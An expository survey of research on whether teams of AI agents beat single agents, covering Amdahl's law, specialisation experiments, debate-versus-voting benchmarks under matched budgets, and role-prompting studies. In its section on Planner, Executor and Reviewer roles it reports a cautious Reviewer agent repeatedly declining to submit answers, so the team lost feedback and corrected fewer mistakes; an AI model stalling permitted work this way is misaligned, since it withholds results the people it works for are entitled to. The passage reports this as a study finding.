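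Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967, limits the time saved by adding processors to a computation. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel, and the extra processors make that part s times faster, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The remaining fraction, 1 − p, takes as long as before. However many processors there are, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − p), which is 20 times when p = 0.95 and 2 times when p = 0.5. The table treats copies of an AI as the processors and assumes they divide the parallel work evenly.

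| Share of the work that can run in parallel | Speed-up with 4 copies | With 16 | With 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 9.1 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 50.3 | 100 |

Under Amdahl's law, if half the work has to happen in sequence, going from sixteen copies to a hundred adds almost no speed. Even if 95% of the work can be done in parallel, a hundred copies finish only about seventeen times faster than one. These figures leave out the time spent on messages, so a real team would do worse. The law applies to both specialists and generalists, and it concerns only speed. Researchers have since tested how closely teams of language models follow it.

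*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) works out how much of a job can run in parallel for three simple kinds of task, using a mathematical model of the transformer, the design behind most language models. Each of w agents gets an equal share of an input of length N, and the paper counts the total steps, the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another, and the messages.

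One agent can provably imitate any team by playing each member in turn, and the total number of steps stays the same up to a constant factor. Splitting the work therefore cannot greatly reduce the amount of computation. It can reduce the time, but only if the agents exchange more messages as the input grows. If a fixed number of messages is enough for any size of team, a single agent can already solve the task in a fixed number of steps.

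| Task | Example | Time with a team | Messages needed | Effect of adding agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Find one supplier's price in a long list | Constant | Constant | The team can search a longer list, but no faster |
| State tracking | Work out whether a switch is on after a long series of presses | About N/w + log w | Grows with w | The team finishes sooner |
| Reasoning over k linked facts | Find who manages the person who signed the inspection | Grows with k | Grows with k | The team can hold more facts, but takes as long as before |

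State tracking gains the most from dividing the work among agents. Suppose a log records 1,024 attempts to press a switch, some of which failed. A single agent must read all 1,024 entries to work out the switch's final position. Thirty-two agents can each read 32 entries and report whether those entries reverse the switch or leave it as it was. Combining the reports in pairs takes five more rounds, so the whole job takes about 37 steps, ignoring constant factors. With 1,024 agents it takes about 11, but the number of messages rises with the number of agents.

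Splitting up the search for linked facts saves no time, because the second question depends on the answer to the first. Nobody can look up the inspector's manager until someone has found the inspector's name. Much of the factory plan may be like this. If so, twelve specialists who each know one step would spend a lot of time waiting.

These results are exact for the model, but the model simplifies computation by counting every token as one step. A real language model does more work per token as its context grows, so several short contexts can take less computation than one long one. "Up to a constant factor" can also allow a twofold or threefold difference, which would matter to anyone paying for the computation. A single agent can imitate the whole team only if everything the team has read fits in its context window.

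### Two cooks and one pot

Queuing for equipment, as at the single stove in the cooking game, also limits how much work can run in parallel. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) adapts Amdahl's law to predict when this makes specialising worthwhile. Its score estimates how much faster a job gets when another agent joins and does every step alongside the others. For two agents, the calculation halves each step's share of the time if both can do that step at once, leaves the share unchanged if there is room for only one, and takes the reciprocal of the sum.

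Suppose making soup has two steps of equal length, chopping and cooking. There are two chopping boards but only one pot. The score is

1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/2) = 1.33

so two cooks who each make whole soups are only a third faster than one. With two pots the score would be 2. With one pot and one board it would be 1, and the second cook would add nothing. Mieczkowski and colleagues argue that a low score favours specialists. If one cook always chops and the other always cooks, they turn out a soup every half-period once they get going, which is twice the rate of one cook working alone.

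Two generalists can match that rate in this example if one chops while the other uses the pot, and then they swap. The score doesn't account for this because it is calculated as if both cooks do the same step at the same time. Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out generalists who switch roles. The 1.33 speed-up therefore applies only to generalists who don't coordinate.

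A follow-up, *Resource bottlenecks determine when human and machine teams decide to specialise* (2026), reports seven experiments with pairs of people and pairs of AI agents. The human pairs behaved much as the bottleneck rule predicts. Some AI pairs got around the bottlenecks by timing their actions more precisely than people could. If copies of an AI can coordinate that closely, bottlenecks give them less reason than people to take fixed roles.

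To test their prediction, Mieczkowski and colleagues trained pairs of agents in 3,200 different Overcooked-AI kitchens, then compared how often each member of a pair performed each action. A difference of 0 means both did the same mix of jobs, and 1 means they had no jobs in common. The average was 0.77 in kitchens with one pot and 0.57 in kitchens with two. The effect of a second pot was much clearer in a smaller experiment with kitchens of the same size, where the averages were 0.68 and 0.28.

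These experiments measured whether pairs became specialists, not whether specialist pairs made more soup than generalist pairs in the same kitchen. This matters because the agents sometimes specialised where generalists would have done better. In a third experiment, Mieczkowski and colleagues enlarged the kitchen without changing the best strategy for making a three-onion soup, which was for both cooks to do every task. From the smallest kitchen to the largest, the average difference in roles rose from 0.31 to 0.75, while the average reward fell from 13.7 to 6.7. The agents seem to have taken up narrow roles because they were easier to learn.

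Their model also leaves out the extra work of coordinating and of switching between steps, which copies of a language model would have to do. It assumes that all the agents are equally capable, which is reasonable for copies of one system but excludes specialists that are better at their own step.

### Agents that can or cannot interpret each other

*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) compares the performance of the two kinds of team, but it defines specialists unusually. Its agents are search procedures that each adjust a few numbers to raise a score. A generalist can take into account the numbers that many other agents control, while a specialist can take into account those of few or no other agents. The specialists therefore have no deeper skill than the generalists.

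Meluso and colleagues tested teams of two to sixteen agents on 30 mathematical tasks, from simple averages to landscapes with many peaks. Each team controlled 32 numbers, so each agent in a team of eight controlled four. They also varied how far an agent could change a number in one step. The table gives average results for teams of eight, with 1 as a perfect score.

| How far each agent can search in one step | Specialists' score | Generalists' score | Specialists' steps | Generalists' steps |
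|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely (±10% of the range) | 0.956 | 0.896 | 11 | 14 |
| Moderately (±1%) | 0.937 | 0.873 | 76 | 59 |
| Narrowly (±0.1%) | 0.628 | 0.674 | 97 | 91 |

Specialists score 6.7% higher than generalists and finish sooner when each agent can search widely. Generalists score 7.3% higher when each agent can search only narrowly. When the search range is intermediate, specialists reach a better result but take longer.

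Meluso and colleagues explain the reversal by how much of the landscape an agent can reach in one step. An agent that can take only tiny steps can reach only the smooth slope around it, so it needs to know which way is up. Information about the other agents' numbers gives it a more accurate direction, so the generalists climb faster. An agent that can take large steps can reach many peaks and has to sample the landscape to find a high one. Each colleague it takes into account adds more numbers to consider. If ten values of each number were worth trying, four numbers would give 10,000 combinations and 32 would give 10^32. With limited computation, the specialists can search their small spaces far more effectively than the generalists can search their enormous ones.

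The explanation depends on how the agents search. Two other search methods produced the same pattern, but agents that tried random changes showed a weaker effect with narrow searches and the opposite result with wide ones. In the narrow case, many teams reached the 100-step limit, so the generalists' lead there may only mean that they had got further by then.

The best mix of specialists and generalists also depended on the task. Teams with many generalists did better on tasks that required finding new solutions, choosing among options or coordinating decisions. On tasks with conflicting objectives, teams of specialists with a few generalists to mediate between them did better. The sizes of these effects are hard to interpret because Meluso and colleagues' figures add the effect of the task itself to the effect of the team's structure.

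These results are difficult to apply to copies of a language model. The agents have no language, so they can't misunderstand each other or leave out an important detail. They don't have to study or use any resources to become specialists. The generalists may know about everything, but each still controls only its own share of the numbers. The smallest team has two members, so the experiment includes nothing like Byrnes's single system that has learned every field. The mechanism may still apply to language models, since a copy that has to consider all twelve aspects of a factory at once faces many more combinations than a copy working on one, although a single model can also work on one aspect at a time.

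*Role of diversity in team performance* (2026) simulates specialists with different functions, which is closer to the clones who study chemistry and accounting. An agent that gets stuck on a task can pass it to another agent. When specialists could pass tasks only to generalists, most mixed teams finished everything, but specialist-only teams did poorly because they had nobody to turn to. When all the agents could communicate, specialist-only teams did better the more their functions varied, because a stuck agent was more likely to find a colleague with the missing expertise. Their poor results under the first rule were therefore partly due to the limit on whom they could ask for help. Copies of an AI can message any other copy, but each still has to recognise which colleague has the knowledge it lacks.

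## Benchmark tests of one agent against a team on the same budget

Many early claims that teams of language models beat single models are unreliable, because the tests compared many model calls with one. If five agents answer a question and then revise their answers after reading each other's, the model has run ten times. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that gets a question wrong on one run may get it right on the next.

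### Debating or voting

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated the effect of extra attempts from that of discussion. Five copies of a small open model answered questions from seven benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, on subjects from arithmetic to medicine. Each copy first answered alone, then read the others' answers and revised its own. A vote over the first answers shows what five attempts achieve without discussion, and comparing it with a vote over the revised answers shows what discussion changed.

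Sajjadi Mohammadabadi averages the results over the two models that Choi and colleagues tested. A single run got 67.0% of the questions right, five debating copies got 71.5%, and a vote over five separate runs got 74.7%. Voting without discussion therefore gained nearly 8 points over a single run, and discussion reduced that gain by about 3 points, to 4.5.

The average fell to 69.5% with three rounds of debate and to 69.1% with five. Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Voting or Consensus?*, also found that adding agents improved a team's results, while adding rounds of discussion before the vote made them worse.

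Arithmetic accounts for much of the gap between voting and debating. The model Qwen2.5 got 99% of the arithmetic questions right by voting and only 76% after a debate. Without arithmetic, voting's average lead shrinks to about 1 point, and debate did better in 6 of the 14 combinations of model and benchmark. The results suggest that discussion adds little, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

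Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for this. They model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer, and assume that the agent adds one to an answer's weight each time it reads that answer. An agent that starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time. If the other agents start with the same weights, five answers will on average contain three right ones and two wrong ones, and reading them will change the agent's weights to 6 and 4. A single debate can drift towards either answer, but the average chance of a right answer stays at 60%.

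Voting over separate attempts can raise accuracy. If five independent attempts are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. A debate also ends in a vote, but the agents have influenced each other by then, so the vote counts fewer independent opinions.

The model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If a sound argument persuaded more often than a faulty one, the average would rise. The proof therefore applies to agents that follow each other's answers, and the experiments suggest that small models often do this.

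### What counts as the same budget

The five-run vote in this comparison was also much cheaper than the debate. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's cost formula, KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r, gives the number of single attempts that would use as many tokens. For five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the prompts (r = 0.5), that is

5 × 2 + 1 × 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 20.

Half of the debate's tokens go to ten model runs and the other half to reading, since each of the five agents reads four answers. The vote over five runs therefore won with about a quarter of the debate's tokens. If the answers were short compared with the question, say r = 0.2, the debate would use as many tokens as 14 attempts, and if they were long, with r = 0.9, it would use as many as 28.

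Under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, a test doesn't always need equal budgets. A tester can credit a gain to teamwork only if the single model had at least as much of the resource as the team, and can rule out a gain if a single model did as well with no more of the resource. By this rule, the overall averages count against debate. The six combinations in which debate came out ahead remain undecided, because a vote over 20 runs might have closed the gap.

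The tester also has to choose which resource to hold equal. The audit lists six: reasoning tokens, all tokens, money, waiting time, independent attempts, and calls to tools or outside checks. Nobody can hold all six equal at once. For example, three agents working side by side may use as many tokens in total as one agent but finish in a third of the time. If the single agent had to stop when they did, it would have used only a third as many tokens.

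### Six kinds of task with tools

The largest controlled comparison is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google and MIT. It tests agents on multi-step tasks that require tools, such as searching the web or editing files. The current version covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and one of five architectures.

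The first architecture is a single agent. In the "independent" team, three agents work separately and an aggregator joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the "centralised" team, an orchestrator assigns work to three agents and checks their results. In the "decentralised" team, three agents debate for three rounds. The "hybrid" team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents write to each other.

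The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the percentage change from that rate for the best and worst of the four teams. On the finance tasks, for example, a gain of 80.8% means a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Analyse companies and markets | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
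| BrowseComp-Plus | Find information across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Run a computer from the command line | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix reported faults in software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Make objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The teams did 0.3% worse than the single agents on average, but the results varied enormously between tasks. The finance tasks were easy to divide. One agent read the regulatory news about a merger, another read the company's filings, a third assessed the effect on its operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent researched these topics one after another and didn't get far with any of them.

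In PlanCraft, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. A centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, an inventory check to a second and the crafting to a third, although they could all see the inventory. The first two agents contributed only messages that the third had to read. The teams in the table lost only a little on software tasks, but Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a loss of nearly half for coding agents working in pairs.

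Kim and colleagues say that they gave single agents and teams the same total number of steps and reasoning tokens, but the budgets look only loosely matched. Their settings allow a single agent at most 10 steps per task, while a centralised team can take up to 45 (five rounds in which three agents take up to three steps each). In practice, single agents took about 7 turns on average and centralised teams about 28. The extra turns may explain part of the gain in finance, but they can't explain the losses in PlanCraft.

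Single agents had about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centralised teams, so on average the single agent could have run three times on the tokens one team used. On the finance tasks, three independent runs would include at least one right answer 72% of the time (1 − 0.651³), more than the team's 63.1%. The 72% is optimistic, because runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistakes and somebody has to recognise the right answer. Kim and colleagues didn't test repeated runs of the single agent. Their independent teams come closest, but those teams don't vote.

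### The 45% threshold

Teams helped less where the single agent was already doing well. Kim and colleagues found that when a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding agents was more likely to reduce performance than to improve it. They then tested this threshold on the software and command-line benchmarks, where it held in 15 of 16 cases (94%). The exception seems to be GPT-5, which fixed 65% of the software faults on its own and 70% in a debating team.

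Each of those 16 cases rests on only 20 tasks, so the margin of error on a single score is typically about 20 percentage points either way. Luck alone would produce some of the pattern, because a single agent that happens to do well will tend to look better than its teams, and one that happens to do badly will tend to look worse.

The 45% figure comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. The term that produces it is statistically significant before correcting for the fact that the results come from only six benchmarks (p = 0.004), but not after (p = 0.105). Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but they base this on a different term, which remains significant after the correction. That term shows that every arrangement scores higher on tasks where the single agent scores higher, which is a weaker claim than the threshold.

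The full formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on configurations left out of the fitting (R² = 0.373). A simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing. But within the benchmarks included in the fitting, the full formula picked the best architecture 87% of the time, compared with 20% for a random guess.

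*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version that Nature Machine Intelligence published in 2026, calls the 45% threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle. I wouldn't claim more than that, because some results don't fit the threshold neatly. On WorkBench, a single agent scored well above 45%, yet a debating team still did slightly better. On BrowseComp-Plus, the single agent scored further below the threshold than on the finance tasks, but the best team gained far less, presumably because the work was harder to divide.

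The nine models behind the formula are GPT-5 and its mini and nano versions, Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5. Kim and colleagues later tried three newer ones on 100 web-research questions:

| Model | Single agent | Best team |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 36% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 34% | 48% |

These results fit the threshold, since the model that started at 45% gained least. They also show that newer models can still benefit a good deal from a team. The formula predicted that the hybrid would be best for all three, but the hybrid was best for none. Working alone, Gemini 3.0 Flash solved 80% of the software tasks, and no team beat that.

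The 45% threshold applies to a model's score on a particular task, so a stronger model doesn't make teams permanently obsolete. It will pass the threshold on old benchmarks, but people will then give it harder work, on which it will start below 45% again.

### Errors and the size of the team

A centralised team's orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer. Kim and colleagues estimate that errors grew by a factor of 4.4 in centralised teams, 7.8 in debating teams, and 17.2 in independent teams, which had no central check.

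These numbers estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on an analysis of the tokens in the agents' working. They don't mean that independent teams gave seventeen times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times the single agents' rate of 53.4%, and centralised teams failed about as often as single agents. An orchestrator that checks the team's work seems useful, but mainly because it corrects a problem that a single agent doesn't have.

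The same experiments give a rough measure of how coordination costs grow, which Becker and Murphy's formula needs. The number of turns rose with about the 1.7th power of the number of agents. Turns per agent therefore rose with about the 0.7th power, somewhat less steeply than the communication channels per member in Brooks's count. Extended to ten agents, the curve predicts 157 turns for work that a single agent does in about 7. That is a long extrapolation, since most of the teams had only three or four agents, and the curve also mixes different architectures. When Kim and colleagues varied the size of the team, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents, and debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer.

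### Equal thinking tokens

Tran and Kiela instead held thinking tokens equal, which are the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. They did not count the prompt or the answer. Their questions require several linked facts. For example, a model might have to name the mayor of the town where the architect of the museum that owns a certain painting was born. They tested Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on two sets of such questions, with six budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens.

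The single agent could spend the whole budget on one line of reasoning. The five kinds of team had to share it:

- In a sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, and each worker passes its result to the next.
- In a subtask team, workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- A role team has two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic.
- In a debate, two agents answer and then criticise each other.
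- In an ensemble, several agents answer separately and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers over all the models and both sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
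| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent has the best average score at every budget from 500 tokens upwards. At 1,000 tokens it leads the debaters by 3 points, but at 10,000 it leads the role team by only 0.3, which is effectively a tie. By then the single agent has stopped improving, while most of the teams are still catching up.

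On a budget of 100 tokens the result reverses, and four of the five teams beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for either side to reason usefully. The teams may also have benefited because messages between agents don't count as thinking, so a team with almost no thinking allowance can still reason in them. Much of the reversal comes from Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose thinking budget Tran and Kiela found hard to enforce through its interface.

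The budgets were ceilings, and the single agent often stopped well short of them. On the harder set of questions, with 1,000 tokens allowed, Gemini 2.5 Flash used roughly 200 to 300 tokens when working as a single agent and about twice that when working as a sequential team. The single agent's lead is therefore more convincing than it would be if both had used the same number of tokens. A longer prompt that told the single agent to consider several readings of the question before answering sometimes improved its results further. With Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5,000 tokens, this prompt raised the single agent's score on the harder questions from 41.9% to 45.5%, compared with 47.0% for a team of debaters.

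The single agent and the sequential team often succeeded on different questions. Of the 1,175 questions in that 1,000-token test with Flash, both got 265 right, the single agent alone got another 124, and the team alone got 72. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would have scored 39%, against 33% for the single agent. When only the team was right, it had considered about twice as many people, places and things as the single agent, which had settled on an answer too early. When only the single agent was right, the team had usually drifted away from the question. In 23 cases, the team's reasoning contained the right answer but its final reply did not.

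Tran and Kiela also removed the limit on thinking and tested a series of Gemini versions. Both arrangements did better with stronger models, and the single agent stayed level with the sequential team or slightly ahead. This agrees with their information-theory argument, though the near-ties at high budgets suggest that good teams do almost as well as a single agent.

### The audit of nine studies

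Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit collects 516 team configurations from nine studies, including those by Choi, Tran and Kim and their colleagues. In the five studies that compared teams with both a single run and a set of sampled runs, teams beat the single run in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those 123, the team did not beat the sampled runs. Only about 15 of these 53 wins over the single run had appeared large enough to distinguish from chance.

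The teams scored 4.2 points lower on average than sampled or budget-matched opponents. Of the 516 configurations, 356 failed to beat an opponent with no more resources than they had, 51 beat one, and the published figures are insufficient to tell for the other 109. The choice of opponent can determine whether a method wins or loses. One team design was 8.9 points ahead in the paper that introduced it but 2.4 points behind in a later audit.

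The averages describe these nine studies and aren't a reliable estimate for teams in general. Six of the nine were designed to question the value of teams, and more than a third of the configurations come from a single study. The audit includes only the software and command-line results from Kim and colleagues, so it omits the large gains they found in finance.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a new test that measured the budget in total tokens. Five copies of Llama 3.1 8B debated 250 hard multiple-choice questions for three rounds and got 56.7% right, using about 19,600 tokens per question. A vote over 16 separate runs got 58.1% right, using about 14,000 tokens per question. The difference in accuracy is within the margin of error, but the result rules out a large advantage for debate.

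In a control condition, the agents received messages about unrelated questions instead of each other's answers. They still got 55.0% right, compared with 40.8% for a single run, so nearly all of the debate's apparent gain remained when the messages were irrelevant. Real debate also led all five agents to give the same wrong answer on 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five separate runs, so a user who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have been misled much more often.

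### Why the results seem to disagree

In the headline numbers, teams showed a large benefit in Kim and colleagues' study and none in the others, mostly because the studies held different things equal. Choi and colleagues matched the number of first attempts, Tran and Kiela matched thinking tokens, and Kim and colleagues aimed to match steps, but their teams used more turns and more tokens overall. A centralised team that analyses companies better but uses three times as many tokens can outperform a single agent when steps are matched and do worse when tokens are matched.

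The tasks differ as well. Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions contain everything the agents need, and their answers are easy to count in a vote. Financial analysis requires agents to find documents, and the search can be split into largely independent parts, so three agents return with material that none of them had at the start. The case for a team is strongest there, though it supports dividing only the reading. Linked questions and Minecraft recipes offer much less work to divide.

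### What these tests leave out

In nearly all of these experiments, the team members were copies with identical weights. Some had different instructions, such as the sceptic and the fact extractor, but none had learned a subject that the others didn't know. Kim and colleagues did no fine-tuning and leave specialised models to future work. The tests therefore mostly compare one generalist with a team of generalists, unlike Byrnes's example, in which the clones go away to study before they plan the chemical factory.

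These tests are therefore good evidence about how much coordination lowers a team's score, but weak evidence about learned specialisation. If a team of identical copies scores 4 points lower than a single agent, a specialist team would have to gain more than 4 points from its extra knowledge to beat the single agent, and the tests don't show whether it would.

Kim and colleagues tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models, or models from different companies, on the web-research questions. The centralised teams scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, and the debating teams scored 2 points higher. But a weaker model is not a specialist, because it has less knowledge of most subjects without having more knowledge of any one.

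The tasks were also short. Many took a few hundred or a few thousand tokens, and a typical finance question would take an expert 15 to 30 minutes. Over hours or days of work, a single agent can fill its context window and lose track of what it has done, which may give a team an advantage that these benchmarks could not measure.

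## Experiments on giving agents different roles or knowledge

Other experiments make the team members different, from giving each its own job title in the prompt to using separately trained models.

### A title, a tool or a method

Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested how much a role adds when nothing else changes. They asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to write programs that learn to predict something, such as star ratings on the review site Yelp, from a table of data. They ran the programs and scored the predictions. Some prompts gave the model a title, such as "data scientist" or "engineer". Others gave it a written procedure like one an experienced data scientist would follow, or a tool that reported what each column of the data contained.

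The table shows F1 scores on four datasets. F1 is high only when a program finds most of the cases it should find and reports few false ones. A perfect score is 100.

| Added to the prompt | WiFi | EU-IT | Yelp | Volkert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.3 | 35.0 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| The title "data scientist" | 37.3 | 34.8 | 41.9 | 65.3 |
| A tool that describes the data | 62.0 | 25.6 | 40.8 | 64.6 |
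| A written procedure | 67.0 | 36.8 | 96.0 | 94.6 |

None of the four titles changed a score by more than half a point. The tool helped a great deal on the WiFi data but hurt performance on EU-IT, where Orogat and colleagues think it drew the model towards columns it could not use. The procedure, used without any title, produced the largest gains.

Each setting ran only once, so the smaller differences mean little. Some of the large ones are suspicious too. Given both a procedure and a title, the model scored a perfect 100 on Yelp, which is hard to believe for star ratings. The programs may have used another column that contained the answer.

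All these tests used a single agent. They suggest that a role helps when it includes useful instructions or information, but one copy could follow an accounting procedure for one task and a chemical engineering procedure for the next.

### Planner, Executor and Reviewer

In a team, roles also divide the work and determine who makes the final decision. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, gave three copies of a model the roles of Planner, Executor and Reviewer. The Planner broke the problem down without answering it, the Executor worked out an answer, and the Reviewer decided whether to submit it. An evaluator that had the correct answer then passed or failed the submission, and sent back a hint after a failure. In the comparison team, all three copies had the same short prompt to solve the problem together, and the third copy to speak decided whether to submit. Both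 teams had at most six cycles, and each copy took one turn per cycle.

The roles produced specialisation. In the first cycle, all three copies gave their own final answer at most 12% of the time with roles, compared with 88% to 97% of the time without them. But the specialised teams' first submissions were no better. Of the three models tested on competition mathematics, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.3 did about equally well with and without roles, and gpt-oss did 5 points better without them. Two of the models were also tested on college science problems, where roles made no difference to the first submissions.

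The teams diverged after a wrong answer. These are Gemma 4's results on 1,600 mathematics problems:

| | With roles | Without roles |
|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 80.2% | 80.2% |
| Wrong first answers later corrected | 22.2% | 60.9% |
| Submissions per problem first answered wrongly | 1.27 | 3.20 |
| Right in the end | 84.6% | 92.1% |

The team without roles corrected more of its mistakes than the team with roles in all five combinations of model and subject. This seems to be because the Reviewer often refused to submit an answer. On 84 of the 316 problems that Gemma's role team got wrong at first, the team submitted no answer in six cycles, so it never received a hint.

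Yang, Li and colleagues checked this by keeping the role prompts unchanged but submitting the team's answer in every cycle, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the share of mistakes corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%, about the same as the 54.9% for the team without roles. They also compared the two teams after equal numbers of verdicts, and the gap almost disappeared. The division of labour itself therefore seems to have made little difference. Most of the damage came from giving a cautious agent control over the team's access to feedback.

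The experiment also shows how missing feedback can distort a test of roles. Agents receive feedback through their prompts, so a researcher who deletes the role prompts can easily delete the feedback too. The team without roles corrected only 5.1% of its mistakes when it received no feedback. Next to that figure, the role team's 22.2% would have looked like strong evidence for specialists.

When an evaluator knows the right answer, the team that consults it most has an advantage. Programmers have something similar when they can run a full set of tests, but the designers of a chemical factory can't submit six plans to a judge who already has the correct one. Where each check is expensive or unreliable, a strict Reviewer would be more useful than it was here.

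A single copy of Gemma 4 also did slightly better than the role team, with a final accuracy of 86.9%, and it used fewer than half as many model calls (3.2 per problem against 6.8). For gpt-oss, the single copy and the role team scored too close together to say which was better. The single-copy results come from an earlier set of runs. They also don't settle whether a team is worthwhile, because Gemma's team of generalists without roles beat the single copy by about 5 points when the team had feedback. Nobody has checked whether the single copy would do as well as that team if it made as many calls.

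### Five roles for a mathematics problem

In *AGENTGROUPCHAT-V2*, Gu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report a much better result for roles. They gave teams of two to five copies of Qwen2.5-72B a hundred problems from the hardest level of MATH, a set of school and competition problems. In some teams every copy was "a math expert", while in others each copy had its own job, such as finding errors, building the argument, extracting the key facts, calculating, or verifying the final answer.

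Averaged over discussions of two to five rounds, the teams with distinct jobs improved from 32.5% with two copies to 53.5% with five, while the teams of identical experts fell from 34.5% to 31.5%. Gu and colleagues conclude that specialists bring new perspectives as a team grows, while identical experts repeat each other.

The experiment did not match budgets across team sizes. In a three-round discussion, five copies take fifteen turns and two take six, and the paper reports no token counts for either. The rise from 32.5% to 53.5% therefore combines the effects of more roles and more work. But extra turns can't easily explain the 22-point gap between the two kinds of five-member team, because both had the same number of copies and rounds.

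The instructions are a more likely explanation. Each copy with a distinct job was told what to do, whereas a "math expert" was given only a title. A fairer comparison would be with a team in which every copy had all five instructions. The teams of identical experts were also surprisingly weak. They used several times as much compute as a single copy reasoning step by step, but scored lower than the 48.25% it got on problems of the same difficulty.

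The five specialists beat that single agent by only about 5 points on average, and a score on a hundred problems has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The specialists also took between ten and twenty-five turns, while the single agent made one attempt. Gu and colleagues did not include a comparison with sampling and voting, so the gain over one agent could come entirely from extra attempts.

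### Copies that sound different and models that are different

In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of giving agents personas (described characters, such as "a careful logician") from the effect of using different models. Teams of two to sixteen agents answered questions from seven benchmarks and then voted or debated. The agents were small models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families.

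The table gives the results for voting. The last two columns come from ARC, a set of science questions.

| What differed between members | Best overall accuracy at any team size | Accuracy on ARC | Effective channels on ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.5% | 81.3% | 1.20 |
| Persona | 66.0% | 81.5% | 1.35 |
| Model | 71.5% | 83.8% | 1.25 |
| Model and persona | 76.9% | 87.5% | 1.52 |

Copies share their weights, so only the row for personas applies to them. Personas alone added half a point. Using different models added 6 points, and giving those models personas added another 5.

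"Effective channels" is an estimate of how many independent lines of reasoning a team produces. A separate model turns each answer, with its reasoning, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers measure how similar the lists are. They arrange the similarities in a matrix, scale it so that its eigenvalues λ add up to 1, and calculate

K* = 2^(−Σ λ log₂ λ)

If two answers have nothing in common, K* is 2. If their similarity is 0.9, the eigenvalues are 0.95 and 0.05 and K* is only 1.22, so the second agent adds about a fifth of a channel.

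On ARC, personas raised K* by 0.15 and accuracy by 0.2 points, while using different models raised K* by only 0.05 but accuracy by 2.5 points. The copies with personas seem to have written more varied explanations while making much the same mistakes. Yang, Qu and colleagues acknowledge that K* measures variety in meaning, not useful information, and that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helps.

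Their mathematical model explains why adding identical copies soon stops helping. If each independent channel has a probability α of revealing any given piece of missing evidence, the expected share still missing after K channels is at most (1 − α)^K. With α = 0.3, that is at most 24% after four channels and 6% after eight. New agents that only repeat the old ones don't increase K, so accuracy stops rising. In the experiments, accuracy levelled off with about four members in teams of identical agents and about eight in mixed teams.

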